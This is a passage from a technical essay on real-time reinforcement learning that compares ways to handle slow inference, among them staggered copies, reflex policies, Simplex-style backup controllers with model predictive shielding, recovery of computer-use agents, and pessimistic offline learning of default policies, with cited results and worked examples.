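The proof in their appendix supports this reading. It bounds the time between actions by the inference time divided by the number of copies when the agent acts less than once per step, and sets it to one step otherwise. The minimum also appears in the version that Riemer and colleagues published at the ICLR conference. It does not affect the conclusion, because the formulas for $N^*_{\mathcal{I}}$ follow from the correct cases.

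Chunks of several actions fill the gap with less computation, since one network computes them all at once. Riemer and colleagues object that longer chunks take longer to compute, so chunks can't eliminate inaction for every network. Learning also becomes harder. With six possible actions per frame, there are 1,296 possible chunks of four. Their lower bound on learning regret grows with the square root of the number of choices, which rises from about 2.4 to 36.

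### What a late action costs

Staggering doesn't make any single computation faster, so every action still rests on an old observation. The bound on delay regret is

$$\Delta_{\text{delay}}(\tau) \in \Omega\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar{\tau}_{\mathcal{I}}} \times \mathbb{E}\!\left[1 - (p_{\text{minimax}})^{\lceil \tau_\theta/\tau_{\mathcal{M}} \rceil}\right]\right) .$$

Here Ω means "at least in proportion to", $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inference times, and the exponent is the number of environment steps that pass during one inference. $p_{\text{minimax}}$ measures how predictable the environment is. Each state and action has a most likely next state, and $p_{\text{minimax}}$ is the smallest of the probabilities of these next states. It equals 1 if the environment is fully predictable.

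Riemer and colleagues derive the bound from a long cycle of states, each with its own correct action. At every step the world stays where it is with probability *p* and otherwise moves to the next state. An action chosen for the state of *k* steps ago is correct if the world has not moved since, which has probability $p^k$. For a delay of 70 steps,

$$1 - 0.99^{70} \approx 0.51, \qquad 1 - 0.999^{70} \approx 0.07 .$$

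The agent's actions are wrong about half the time if the world changes once in a hundred steps, and 7% of the time if it changes once in a thousand.

Staggering can greatly reduce the reward an agent loses. If losses equal the two worst-case expressions and one unit of reward is at stake in each of 70 frames, a sequential agent loses 69 units to inaction and a fraction of a unit to delay, whether *p* is 0.99 or 0.999. An agent with 70 staggered copies loses nothing to inaction, but it loses about 35 units to delay at *p* = 0.99 and about 5 at *p* = 0.999.

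The cycle is a poor worst case for much longer delays, because an agent could guess that the world has moved on by a few states and act accordingly. Letting the world jump to a random state instead of the next one would fix this. The bound also counts changes that make no difference to the agent, such as a new colour on a passing car. Riemer and colleagues give a tighter version that counts only changes that alter which action is best.

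A common remedy for delay is to tell the policy which actions have taken effect since its observation. This also doesn't work with many staggered copies, because when one copy starts computing, the others haven't yet chosen those actions.

### A short path through the network

Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, address the delay inside a single neural network. A network normally processes each observation one layer at a time, so if it has five layers and each takes one frame, it produces an action every five frames. Anokin and colleagues run all the layers at once, as on an assembly line, so that the first layer starts on a new observation while the second works on the previous one. The network then produces an action every frame, but each action is still based on an observation from five frames earlier.

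Anokin and colleagues' remedy is the temporal skip connection, which lets a recent observation bypass most of the layers. The output then combines a five-frame-old observation that has passed through every layer with a one-frame-old observation that has passed through only one. In the worst-case bound, the exponent falls from the number of layers in the network to one. With *p* = 0.99, the loss per step drops from about 0.05 to 0.01. They also feed the agent's recent actions back into the network, because the effect of a new action depends on earlier ones. Without a record of those actions, learning becomes unstable.

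They tested these networks on four simulated bodies that learn to run or hop, six simplified Atari games and two small grid puzzles. A score of 1 is what the same learning method achieves with no delay. With the best type of skip connection for each group, the average scores were 0.79 for the moving bodies, 0.52 for the Atari games and 0.96 for the puzzles. Better training is unlikely to close the gap, because the short path reacts quickly but can't represent everything the full network can. When the researchers trained a delayed network to copy an undelayed policy that earned 11,000 points on one running task, the copy earned 7,590, close to what the same network had reached by learning directly.

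The measured speed gains vary widely with the hardware. On a 32-core processor, running the layers in parallel made a 10-layer network 6% faster and barely sped up deeper ones. On a data-centre graphics chip, it made a 100-layer network 350% faster. But the agents that Anokin and colleagues trained had at most five layers, so nobody has yet shown good control from the deep networks that gain the most.

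This design does not always eliminate the default either. If one layer takes longer than one environment step, the agent repeats its last action in the meantime. When a layer takes four steps, most actions are repeats. One simulated body, a one-legged hopper, did as well under those conditions as with no delay, so frequent use of a default isn't harmful in every environment.

### A reflex that acts while the agent plans

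*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns which situations need a quick response and which benefit from more thought. Its main policy is a planner in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which simulates many possible continuations before it moves. A small network called the gate sets the number of frames, *k*, that the planner may use, based on the current state of the game. A reflex policy acts for the first *k* − 1 frames, and the planner's choice takes effect on the last. The reflex policy is the planner's neural network without the search, and it selects an action in about two milliseconds.

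The gate learns from the value of each decision,

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k})\right] ,$$

where γ again gives later rewards less weight. The sum includes the rewards that come in while the reflex policy is acting. If waiting lets a ghost catch Pac-Man, the loss appears in the score, so Muppidi and colleagues need no artificial penalty for thinking. The planner also simulates the reflex policy's next moves, and so it plans for the state in which its action will land. This removes much of the staleness that troubles other methods, but it requires a perfect simulator of the game.

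The planner gets 32 simulations per frame whatever the gate decides, so the methods differ only in how they distribute the same computation:

| Game | Best fixed planning time | Score with it | Score with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 |

An agent that plans for one frame at a time never uses the reflex policy. In Pac-Man and Tetris, agents that always planned for three frames, and so left two of every three frames to the reflex policy, did better than agents that never used it. This result weakens the case for running a default policy as little as possible. That case assumes the default policy is bad, and an agent with a competent one can let it act more often.

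In Pac-Man, the gate chose the shortest planning time when a ghost was close and the longest when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris it did almost the opposite, planning longest on crowded boards, where a badly placed piece does the most harm. Both patterns make sense for a high score, but only the Pac-Man pattern resembles a safety rule, which would require the agent to plan for longer only where it can safely wait longer. Muppidi and colleagues trained the gate for reward alone, so nothing prevents it from accepting a small risk of losing the game in return for more points.

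They also ran the game on one graphics chip and the planner on another, without retraining. Across 45 combinations of game, chip and speed, scores at nine frames a second stayed close to those in simulation. The fastest chip rarely missed a deadline, but the slowest could not keep up at the highest frame rates.

### Language models under time pressure

Language models have the same problem on a longer timescale, since they may write thousands of tokens before they act. Wen and colleagues call their environment of three test games Real-Time Reasoning Gym and their pair of models AgileThinker. The slow model reasons without interruption in a planning thread. The fast model runs in a reactive thread that starts only near the end of each game step, so that it can use the latest state and as much of the plan as possible.

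The length of the reactive thread's turn needs tuning. When each step allowed 8,000 tokens, the reactive thread did best with about 5,000 in Freeway and about 2,000 in Snake and Overcooked. With only 500, it had too little time to use the plan. Shrinking the step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 ruined the planning agent's score, but AgileThinker's fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. AgileThinker kept its advantage in a test that measured time by the clock, scoring 0.88 in Freeway, 0.45 in Snake and 0.89 in Overcooked. But each game step in that test lasted six minutes, which is far too slow for a machine that has to avoid a collision.

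Schneider and colleagues argue against a fixed division between thinking and acting, and they train one model to manage its own time. The model practises in a game that keeps moving while it reasons, and new observations enter its context during that reasoning, so it can change its mind about a move. They raise the time pressure gradually by starting with 1,600 tokens per game step and shrinking this allowance by a constant proportion (about 20% if the target is 50 tokens) every 40 training steps.

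The Snake experiment added the parts one at a time and measured the share of the available reward that the model earned. The new task in the last two columns did not appear in training.

| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | Familiar tasks, 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | New task, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused game | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Moving game | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
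| With new observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| With rising time pressure | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Practice in a moving game accounts for most of the improvement. Fresh observations help mainly when the model has time to use them. The gradual schedule helps most on familiar tasks at high speed and adds only 3 points on the new task at 50 tokens.

Schneider and colleagues also report that their model beat AgileThinker by a wide margin, but the comparison is weak evidence about the two designs in general. They built their version of AgileThinker from a 4-billion-parameter model trained in a paused game and allowed it 50 to 400 tokens per step. Wen and colleagues used the much larger DeepSeek models and allowed at least 4,000 tokens per step.

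Even at 400 tokens per step, the fully trained model lost 3.4% of Frogger games on the new task through inaction. At that speed, a model forced to answer within every step won slightly more games, 97.2% against 94.6%. A hard deadline therefore works well if it leaves enough time to think. The training schedule also requires control over the speed of the world, which Schneider and colleagues acknowledge is impossible outside a simulation. A robot would have to train in simulation and then cope with a real environment that might differ.

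### When the default runs anyway

Some of these methods reduce inaction by running another policy when the planner has no action ready. Muppidi and colleagues' reflex policy controls the game at those times, so it is effectively a default policy, and its success is evidence in favor of improving β. AgileThinker's reactive thread has a similar role, although it can use the planner's unfinished work.

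Staggering keeps the main policy in control, but it can't shorten the agent's reaction time to something new. The robot arm described earlier descends 2 millimetres per control step, and its main policy takes 405 milliseconds, or 21 steps when rounded up. With 21 staggered copies, the arm receives an action from the main policy at every step. If someone puts an egg 30 millimetres below it, the arm reaches the egg at the 15th step, but the first action that takes account of the egg arrives 21 steps after the egg appears. A sequential agent whose default is to stop would move for one step in every 21. It would descend at most 2 millimetres before responding to the egg, but it would work at about a twentieth of the speed.

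Constant action is therefore safer than the default only where an outdated decision is a better guide than β. That is plausible for a car on a bend, whose course the main policy could predict when it made the decision, but much less so where people and objects can appear without warning. Riemer and colleagues concede that acting on earlier states can be unsafe in unpredictable environments, and for that reason they suggest improving β.

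Staggering does not protect an agent from a fault that stops every copy at once, such as a power cut, a crash in shared software or the loss of a network connection. The default then runs until somebody repairs the fault, which might take minutes or hours. The failure of a single copy is milder. With 70 copies on the Game Boy, it would leave one frame in 70 to the default, which would take over about 3,070 times an hour for one frame each time.

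A default that runs only after a breakdown is riskier at each handover than one that runs between ordinary actions. In the routine case, the designer knows roughly how long each wait will last, and thousands of handovers an hour soon reveal a weakness. After a breakdown, the default has to cope for an unknown length of time, from whatever state the machine was in, with little experience to show that it works. Keeping the agent acting is a sound way to reduce exposure to a bad default, but an agent that can break down still needs a default that can bring it to a safe state without help from the main policy.

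## The case for a backup controller with a proven route to safety

Control engineers design the safe default first. They choose a simple backup controller, work out the states from which it is certain to reach safety, and let the main policy act only while the machine stays within those states. The main policy can then be slow, untested or wrong, because the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

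### The Simplex architecture

The approach goes back to the 1990s, when a group at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, a way of organising control software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted factories to be able to install new software without shutting down. Their paper, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describes a plant whose manager turned down a better production process because the last attempt to change the control code had halted production.

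Running the software on several computers and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this problem. If only a minority of the computers have the new version, those running the old version always outvote them. If a majority have it, one bug brings the system down. Simplex instead pairs the new program with a simple, trusted one, and a monitor switches to the trusted program when the new one becomes dangerous. In a demonstration with a pendulum balanced upright, audience members rewrote the control software while it was running. They could insert any bug they liked, but according to Sha and colleagues their changes could only improve the control.

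In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) has the monitor reject any command that might lead to instability and accept every other command. The monitor only has to predict the resulting state and check that the trusted controller could cope with it, not judge whether the command is good. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which normally flies on software written for that aircraft but has a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The new software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second controller can stabilise.

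A backup can also take over when the main program is late. Sha describes pairing a fast, unverified sorting program with a slow, verified one. If the fast program hasn't delivered a correctly sorted list when a timer runs out, the slow one sorts the list. Sha and colleagues also suggest giving the safety controller priority on the processor, so that a main program stuck in a long computation can't delay it. A default policy needs both the timer and the priority to start on time.

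### Checking the way back before each action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) turns the monitor's rule into an algorithm for learned policies. The algorithm needs a backup policy $\pi_b$, two sets of states, and an exact model of the machine, $s' = f(s,a)$, which gives the next state for any state and action. The safe set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the states that meet the safety requirement, such as those where a car isn't touching anything. The invariant set $\mathcal{I}$ is a part of $\mathcal{C}$ that the machine never leaves while the backup is in control. If the backup is to brake, $\mathcal{I}$ could contain all the states where the car is stationary and clear of obstacles.

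The backup's recoverable set, $\mathcal{R}_b$, consists of the states from which $\pi_b$ brings the machine into $\mathcal{I}$ within *N* steps without leaving $\mathcal{C}$. It can be smaller than the set of all recoverable states, since a car that can only escape by swerving is outside $\mathcal{R}_b$ if its backup only brakes. Writing π(*s*) for the action that the main policy proposes, the shielded agent does the following:

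$$\pi_{\text{shield}}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } f(s,\pi(s)) \in \mathcal{R}_b, \\ \pi_b(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Before each action, the algorithm simulates the proposed step followed by up to *N* steps of the backup, and checks whether the simulated machine reaches $\mathcal{I}$ safely. It therefore never has to compute all of $\mathcal{R}_b$.

Bastani proves by induction that the agent stays safe forever:

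1. The agent starts in $\mathcal{I}$, which is part of $\mathcal{R}_b$.
2. Suppose it is in $\mathcal{R}_b$ at step *t*. If the proposed action passes the check, the next state is in $\mathcal{R}_b$, because that is what the check established.
3. If the action fails the check, the backup acts. The agent was in $\mathcal{R}_b$, so the backup had a safe route into $\mathcal{I}$, and one step along that route is still in $\mathcal{R}_b$.

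The agent therefore visits only states in $\mathcal{R}_b$, all of which are safe. The proof uses no property of the main policy, which could be a neural network that nobody understands.

Bastani tested the algorithm on a simulated cart that has to move right while balancing a pole. The main policy had trained on 200-step runs and kept the pole up for that long. In 1,000-step runs, its safety probability was close to zero without the shield but stayed at 100% with it. The shielded cart covered less ground in the shorter runs. When the backup could hold the pole steady but couldn't bring a moving cart to rest, the cart hardly moved, because almost every useful action failed the check.

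A related method, the predictive safety filter, searches for a backup route by optimisation instead of simulating a fixed backup. If the proposed command would leave no backup route, the filter changes the command only as much as needed to keep one available. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes shielding as the simulation-based variant of this filter.

### Allowing for the wait

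Bastani's rule assumes that the main policy has a new proposal ready at every step. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, restate it for a monitor that checks only once every Δ*t* seconds, so the main policy has to be safe for that long before the backup takes over. A slow main policy needs a similar change. Suppose that after each action the ordinary default β runs for at most *W* steps, and that a timer then starts the backup. Write $f^{\beta}_k(s)$ for the state after *k* steps of β. The agent accepts action *a* in state *s* only if

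$$f^{\beta}_k(f(s,a)) \in \mathcal{C} \ \text{ for } k = 0,\dots,W, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f^{\beta}_W(f(s,a)) \in \mathcal{R}_b .$$

In words, the backup must still be able to reach its invariant set after the longest permitted wait.

The induction still works if the agent keeps the last plan that passed the check, which is to follow β until the timer runs out and then switch to the backup. When the main policy proposes an action, the agent adopts it only if it comes with a new plan that passes. Otherwise the agent continues with the old plan, which leads safely into $\mathcal{I}$. This works whether the main policy responds early, late or never. The designer doesn't have to know the longest possible inference time, because *W* is a deadline that the timer enforces.

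The rule also partly solves the problem of outdated actions, because the monitor checks each action against the current state. An outdated action may still be a poor choice, but it can't cut off the route to safety.

The check must be quick and run separately from the main policy. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the shielding check took 1.3 to 2.6 milliseconds on average. Bastani notes that if the check runs out of time, the system can safely treat the proposed action as rejected, since the backup's route is still available. Sensors and switches also add delays, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists enough lead time to cover them as one requirement for safe switching.

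### A braking example

Take a car travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs

$$\frac{15^2}{2 \times 5} = 22.5 \text{ m}$$

to stop. The main policy takes up to 1.2 seconds to decide, and the car holds its speed in the meantime, covering another 18 m. The car can therefore begin a wait only if it has at least 40.5 m clear. With less room than that, the backup has to brake at once.

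The margin of 18 m is speed multiplied by delay. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the switching point using the same logic. Engineers shrink the recoverable set by a margin based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step.

| Speed | Distance covered in 1.2 s | Braking distance | Clear distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
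| 7.5 m/s | 9 m | 5.6 m | 14.6 m |
| 15 m/s | 18 m | 22.5 m | 40.5 m |
| 30 m/s | 36 m | 90 m | 126 m |

The car could also brake during every wait. At 15 m/s it would then need only 22.5 m to stop, but each full wait would slow it by 6 m/s, and it would soon be crawling. Holding speed until only the stopping distance remains, then braking, gives the same protection with less loss of speed. With 60 m clear, the car can hold its speed for 2.5 seconds, its safe waiting time, before the timer has to start the brakes.

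### What the caution costs

A shield rejects any action after which the backup would fail, even if the main policy would have been safe on its own. Kim and colleagues show this in a simulated hallway. A robot has to reach the far end while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup drives the robot into a side pocket. Under model predictive shielding, the main policy stayed in control for 55.3% of the steps, but the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal.

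A more flexible method called gatekeeper solved the task. Shielding checks whether the backup would work after one more interval of the main policy, while gatekeeper searches for the longest period, up to 10 seconds here, after which the backup would work. Leaving the pocket can fail shielding's test but pass gatekeeper's, because the robot may be unable to turn back halfway but safe once it reaches the goal. With gatekeeper, the main policy controlled 87.5% of the steps. In a simulated motorway scenario, it controlled 67.5% with shielding and 100% with gatekeeper. Each figure is an average of only five trials.

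Gatekeeper is harder to use with a slow main policy because it has to simulate what that policy will do over the next several seconds. This is impossible in real time if the policy needs a second for each action. If the robot has already computed a chunk of future actions, Gatekeeper could check that chunk instead.

A larger benchmark study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026), shows more clearly how much shielding reduces reward. Goodall trained shielded agents on ten simulated control tasks, with five runs per task. The shield had a linear backup controller and an invariant set for it, but had to learn the model of the machine from experience. Goodall compared it with two common methods, CPO and PPO-Lag, which train an agent to limit its violations on average and have no backup. In the table, the first number is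 the average return (total reward per run), and the number in brackets is the probability of staying safe at the end of training.

| Task | Shielded agent | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cart while balancing a pole | 30.7 (1.000) | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3 (1.000) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Reach a target behind an obstacle | 22.9 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
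| Drive to a target under a speed limit | 23.0 (1.000) | 22.9 (0.974) | 22.9 (0.000) |

The shielded agents reached a safety probability of 1.000 on all ten tasks. They earned about 80% less return than CPO on the cart task, but no less on the speed-limit task. Some violations occurred early in training, before the learned model was accurate.

The tenth task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward. The shield overrode the main policy at every one of the 1,000 steps, so the robot earned the full bonus for staying upright but nothing for moving. Goodall attributes this to the backup controller and its small invariant set. The formal guarantee was also weaker than the measured result. The shield allowed a risk of one in 10,000 per step, which adds up to 10% over 1,000 steps, so the guaranteed probability of safety was 90%.

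A good backup can keep an agent safe without lowering its returns. In *Safety Gymnasium*, a set of simulated navigation tasks, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that agents trained with a valid filter had no violations and earned returns at least as high as those of unfiltered agents. With an approximate filter, violations were rarer than with no filter but still occurred. The navigation policies in *SAFTER* (2026) still performed well with the filter switched off, which suggests that they had learned to behave in ways that suited the backup. This may explain why filtered agents can earn high returns.

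Results on real machines are encouraging, but there are fewer of them. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes a filter that slows robot arms down along their planned path. Arms with this filter broke no safety constraints in the real-world tests, which included feeding a person with a fork. A different filter, which pushed the robot away from danger, often left it in situations that its main policy had not trained on and could not recover from.

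### Undoing changes on a computer

A software agent has no brakes, and its route to safety usually consists of undoing what it has done. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, define this task formally. The computer is in a harmful state $s_h$, and $S_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of states in which the agent has repaired the harm as far as possible. A recovery ξ is a sequence of states and actions that starts in $s_h$ and ends in a final state $s_T$. The best recovery policy is

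$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\,[R(\xi)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in S_{\text{safe}} ,$$

where *R* scores how well people think the agent handled the recovery. The score is necessary because there are usually several ways back. An agent that has installed malicious software could cut the network connection, restore a backup or wipe the disk, and these differ in speed, thoroughness and side effects.

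Li and colleagues collected 1,130 of people's comparisons between pairs of recovery plans and found that people generally favoured quick, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough ones. They then built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a Linux desktop in which an agent has already caused harm, for instance by posting confidential employee data in a public channel. The baseline was Claude Sonnet 4.5, then the top model on a leading test of computer use. In two improved versions, the agent drafted ten plans and another model picked one.

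| Method of choosing the plan | Rating gain over the baseline | How often people would prefer it to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A general language model with written criteria | 75 points | 61% |
| A small model trained on the comparisons | 120 points | 67% |

The ratings, which use a scale like the one for chess players, show that choosing among plans helps, most of all when the agent has only 15 steps for the repair. But they only compare the methods with one another and do not measure the share of harms that each method reversed. People also disagreed about what a good recovery is, with an agreement score of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues also assume a perfect detector that alerts the agent when harm has occurred.

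The main difference from shielding is timing. A shielded agent checks that a way back to safety exists before it acts, whereas an agent on BackBench looks for one afterwards, when there may be none. Deleting the message with the employee data doesn't help if somebody has already copied the data. Li and colleagues accept that some harm is irreversible and present recovery as an addition to prevention.

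An invented example shows what checking beforehand would involve. An agent is changing an online shop's database so that it stores prices in pence instead of pounds. It converts 1,000 of the million rows each second, and the website will switch to pence when all are done. After 400 seconds, the agent stops to reason about an error message. The website still reads every price as pounds, so a product that should cost £19.99 is on sale for £1,999 if its row is among the 400,000 already converted. Doing nothing is the worst default here, because customers keep seeing wrong prices for as long as the agent thinks. Rolling back would make the prices consistent again in 400 seconds, and finishing would do so in 600. If the agent had stopped 200 seconds later, finishing would have been quicker.

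The agent would be allowed to start only if a simple program were ready to complete either route without it. That program would need a record of which rows the agent had converted, because dividing an unconverted price by 100 would create a new error. It would also need a timer so that it could begin while the agent was still thinking.

The agent could avoid the dangerous half-updated state by writing the new prices in a separate column and switching the website over in one step. Sha and colleagues used this method to replace control programs. The new program runs alongside the old one with its output disconnected until it has settled down, and then the system switches to it. The old program stays available until the switch has succeeded, and the system goes back to it if any part of the switch fails. With the separate column, the price change can stop at any row without affecting a customer,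 so the no-op becomes a safe default.

### If the model is wrong

The proof is only as reliable as the model it uses. If the road in the braking example is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², the backup still starts braking with 22.5 m left, as planned, but the car hits the obstacle at about 10.6 m/s. Bastani assumes exact knowledge of the machine and accurate perception of obstacles, and a designer can't take either for granted.

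The usual reply is to plan for the worst case within known limits. If the deceleration lies somewhere between 4 and 6 m/s², the car should plan for 4, which raises the clear distance it needs from 40.5 to 46.1 m. Goodall extends this approach to machines whose behaviour must be learned. The shield uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a margin of error, which is wider where data are scarce. For each future step under the backup, the shield computes a region that very probably contains the machine. It accepts an action only if all the regions lie in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set, so it restricts the agent most where the agent has the least experience and the regions are widest.

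Goodall's regions need no sampling. One alternative is to simulate many random futures and count the failures, but this takes a lot of computation when the tolerated risk is small. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below one in 100,000, a designer needs about 300,000 simulated runs without a failure, and the agent would have to repeat them before every action.

The shield's guarantee depends on reliable margins of error. The early violations in Goodall's experiments happened because the margins were not yet reliable, and on a real machine one of those violations could have caused the permanent loss that the shield was meant to prevent. A designer could reduce this risk by collecting the first data with the backup controller running inside its invariant set. The guarantee also assumes that this set is known, so someone must already understand the machine well enough to compute it.

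### Surprises and places to rest

Even a perfect model of the car doesn't cover everything around it. Goodall assumes that disturbances stay within known bounds, and the calculation for the car assumed that the obstacle doesn't move. If the obstacle might be a vehicle approaching at 10 m/s, the car would need 82.5 m clear, because the vehicle would cover 42 m in the 4.2 seconds that the car needs to decide and stop. Wide bounds therefore make the agent overly cautious, but if the bounds are too narrow, it may meet events that the proof doesn't cover.

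A backup can still be useful outside the bounds. *FAITH* (2026) trains a filter that looks for the action with the lowest predicted peak harm when no safe action is left. The filter let a real humanoid robot regain its balance after a light push without touching nearby boxes. The paper gives no formal guarantee or hardware failure rates, so the filter is a sensible fallback where the proof doesn't apply, but it can't replace the proof.

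The approach also requires a state the machine can safely stay in. Bastani's examples are a walking robot standing upright, a hovering drone and a swimming robot treading water. Many such states are temporary. The drone can hover until its battery runs down, and a car that has stopped for an oncoming vehicle is safe only if the other driver stops too. The designer has to decide how long the state must last, and who or what will end it.

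The machine doesn't need to stand still, as long as the backup can keep it within an invariant set. In Kim and colleagues' motorway scenario, the backup moves the car to another lane and continues driving. Computing the largest possible set is rarely practical, because the computation required by the standard method grows exponentially with the number of state variables. But *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* points out that a small set is enough to start with, since the search for a route into it extends safety to many more states. A small set isn't always enough, though. The one-legged robot's set was so small that the shield found no safe way to leave it.

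Engineers can train part of the backup instead of writing it all by hand. Bastani splits it into a simple controller that holds the machine in the invariant set and a recovery policy that brings the machine there. The controller needs a proof. The recovery policy can be trained with reinforcement learning and needs no proof of its own, because the shield simulates its route before relying on it. A poor recovery policy lowers performance because the shield rejects more actions, but it doesn't make the agent unsafe as long as the simulation is accurate. Without a simulation good enough to check the route, the safety of a learned backup depends on its training data.

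## The case for a default learned pessimistically from data

A company that can't model its machine accurately may still have years of logs from people operating it. The logs show what people did in each situation and how it turned out, so the company can train a default policy on them. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives human driving data and hospital records as examples of such data.

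In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed record and cannot try anything out. This suits a default policy because the training itself can't cause an accident, and the result can be a small network that responds within milliseconds, however long the training took. But ordinary learning algorithms tend to choose actions that look good only because the record contains few examples of them. Pessimistic methods correct for this, so they usually choose an action only if the record contains many examples of it and those examples show good results.

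### Why rarely tried actions look good

The obvious way to estimate an action's value is to average its recorded results. When there are few results, luck can push the average far above or below the true value, so an algorithm that picks the action with the highest average will often pick one with only a few, lucky results. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, because the choice of action and the error in its estimate come from the same data.

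Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and the record contains 10,000 examples of it. Another 20 actions are worth nothing, and each appears once. If single results vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, at least one of the 20 will have a result above 0.5 in more than 999 records out of 1,000. The algorithm will then choose a worthless action despite having strong evidence for a good one.

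The problem gets worse over several steps. An action's estimated value includes the value of the state it leads to, which the algorithm takes from the action with the highest estimate in that state. One lucky outcome in the data can therefore inflate the estimates for every earlier state that leads to it.

An agent that learns while acting would correct the mistake by trying the overrated action. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such agents usually raise their estimates of uncertain actions on purpose, because trying them produces useful data. Offline methods lower these estimates instead. Otherwise, the mistake would not be corrected until the default took control of the real machine.

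### Imitating the record

The simplest offline method is imitation, also known as behavioural cloning. The default chooses each action as often as the people in the record did:

$$\hat{\pi}_{\mathcal{D}}(a|s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)} .$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of times state $s$ appears in the record $\mathcal{D}$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times somebody took action $a$ there. The numerator keeps the default in-distribution, because an action that nobody took in $s$ gets a probability of zero. With camera images, hardly any state appears twice, so designers train a neural network to predict the recorded action instead. The network gives unrecorded actions a low probability, but not always zero.

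Imitation ignores results, so it works only if the recorded behaviour was acceptable. In a hypothetical driving game, a lorry has stopped in the player's lane. The data come from beginners, with each attempt scored from 0 to 1. The player pressed nothing in 10,000 cases, braked in 900 and swerved in 9. An imitator would press nothing 92% of the time, even if that nearly always lost the game.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

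Jin and colleagues use the results as well. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, deals with tasks of *H* steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. It sets the value after the last step to zero and works backwards. At each step *h*, it does the following:

1. For each state and action, it estimates the immediate reward and the average value of the next state from the record.
2. It subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, which is larger where the record is thinner:

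$$\hat{Q}_h(s,a) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\,r_h + \hat{V}_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) \,\big|\, s,a\,\big] - \Gamma_h(s,a) .$$

3. It raises negative values to zero and caps high ones at the most the agent could still earn.
4. It selects the action with the highest value and uses that value when it moves back to the previous step.

The square brackets hold the reward plus the value of the next state, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is the average estimated from the record. The penalty Γ is the part that keeps the policy in-distribution. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action recorded *n* times, the driving game gives these values:

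| Action | Times recorded | Average result | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 900 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Swerve | 9 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Press nothing | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The default policy is to brake, although swerving has the better average. Ten more recordings of swerving with the same average would reverse the choice. Pressing nothing has the smallest penalty but still comes last, because the recordings clearly show that it loses the game. Pessimism favours actions with good evidence behind them and gives inaction no special treatment.

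The method comes with a guarantee. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the error in step 1 is no larger than Γ for every state, action and step at once. Then, with the same probability, the learned policy $\hat{\pi}$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\hat{\pi}}(s) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big] .$$

The proof works because subtracting Γ cancels any overestimate, so no action is chosen just because its value was overestimated. The resulting estimate can still be too low by up to 2Γ, with Γ from error in the data and Γ from the penalty. Summing these shortfalls along the path the best policy would take gives the bound.

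The guarantee therefore depends on how well the record covers good behaviour, and the record can omit thousands of bad actions without weakening it. If braking is the best action in the driving game, the default loses at most 0.07. If swerving is the best, the bound is 0.67, which is nearly useless on a scale from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues also study a class of problems with a simple linear structure. They show that if the recorded runs cover the best policy's route well, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so four times as much data halves it.

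In the earlier example with 20 worthless actions, a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ would still let one of them win about 76% of the time. Tripling the penalty would reduce this to about 0.5%. The penalty has to be larger when there are more actions, since each one is another chance for a lucky result.

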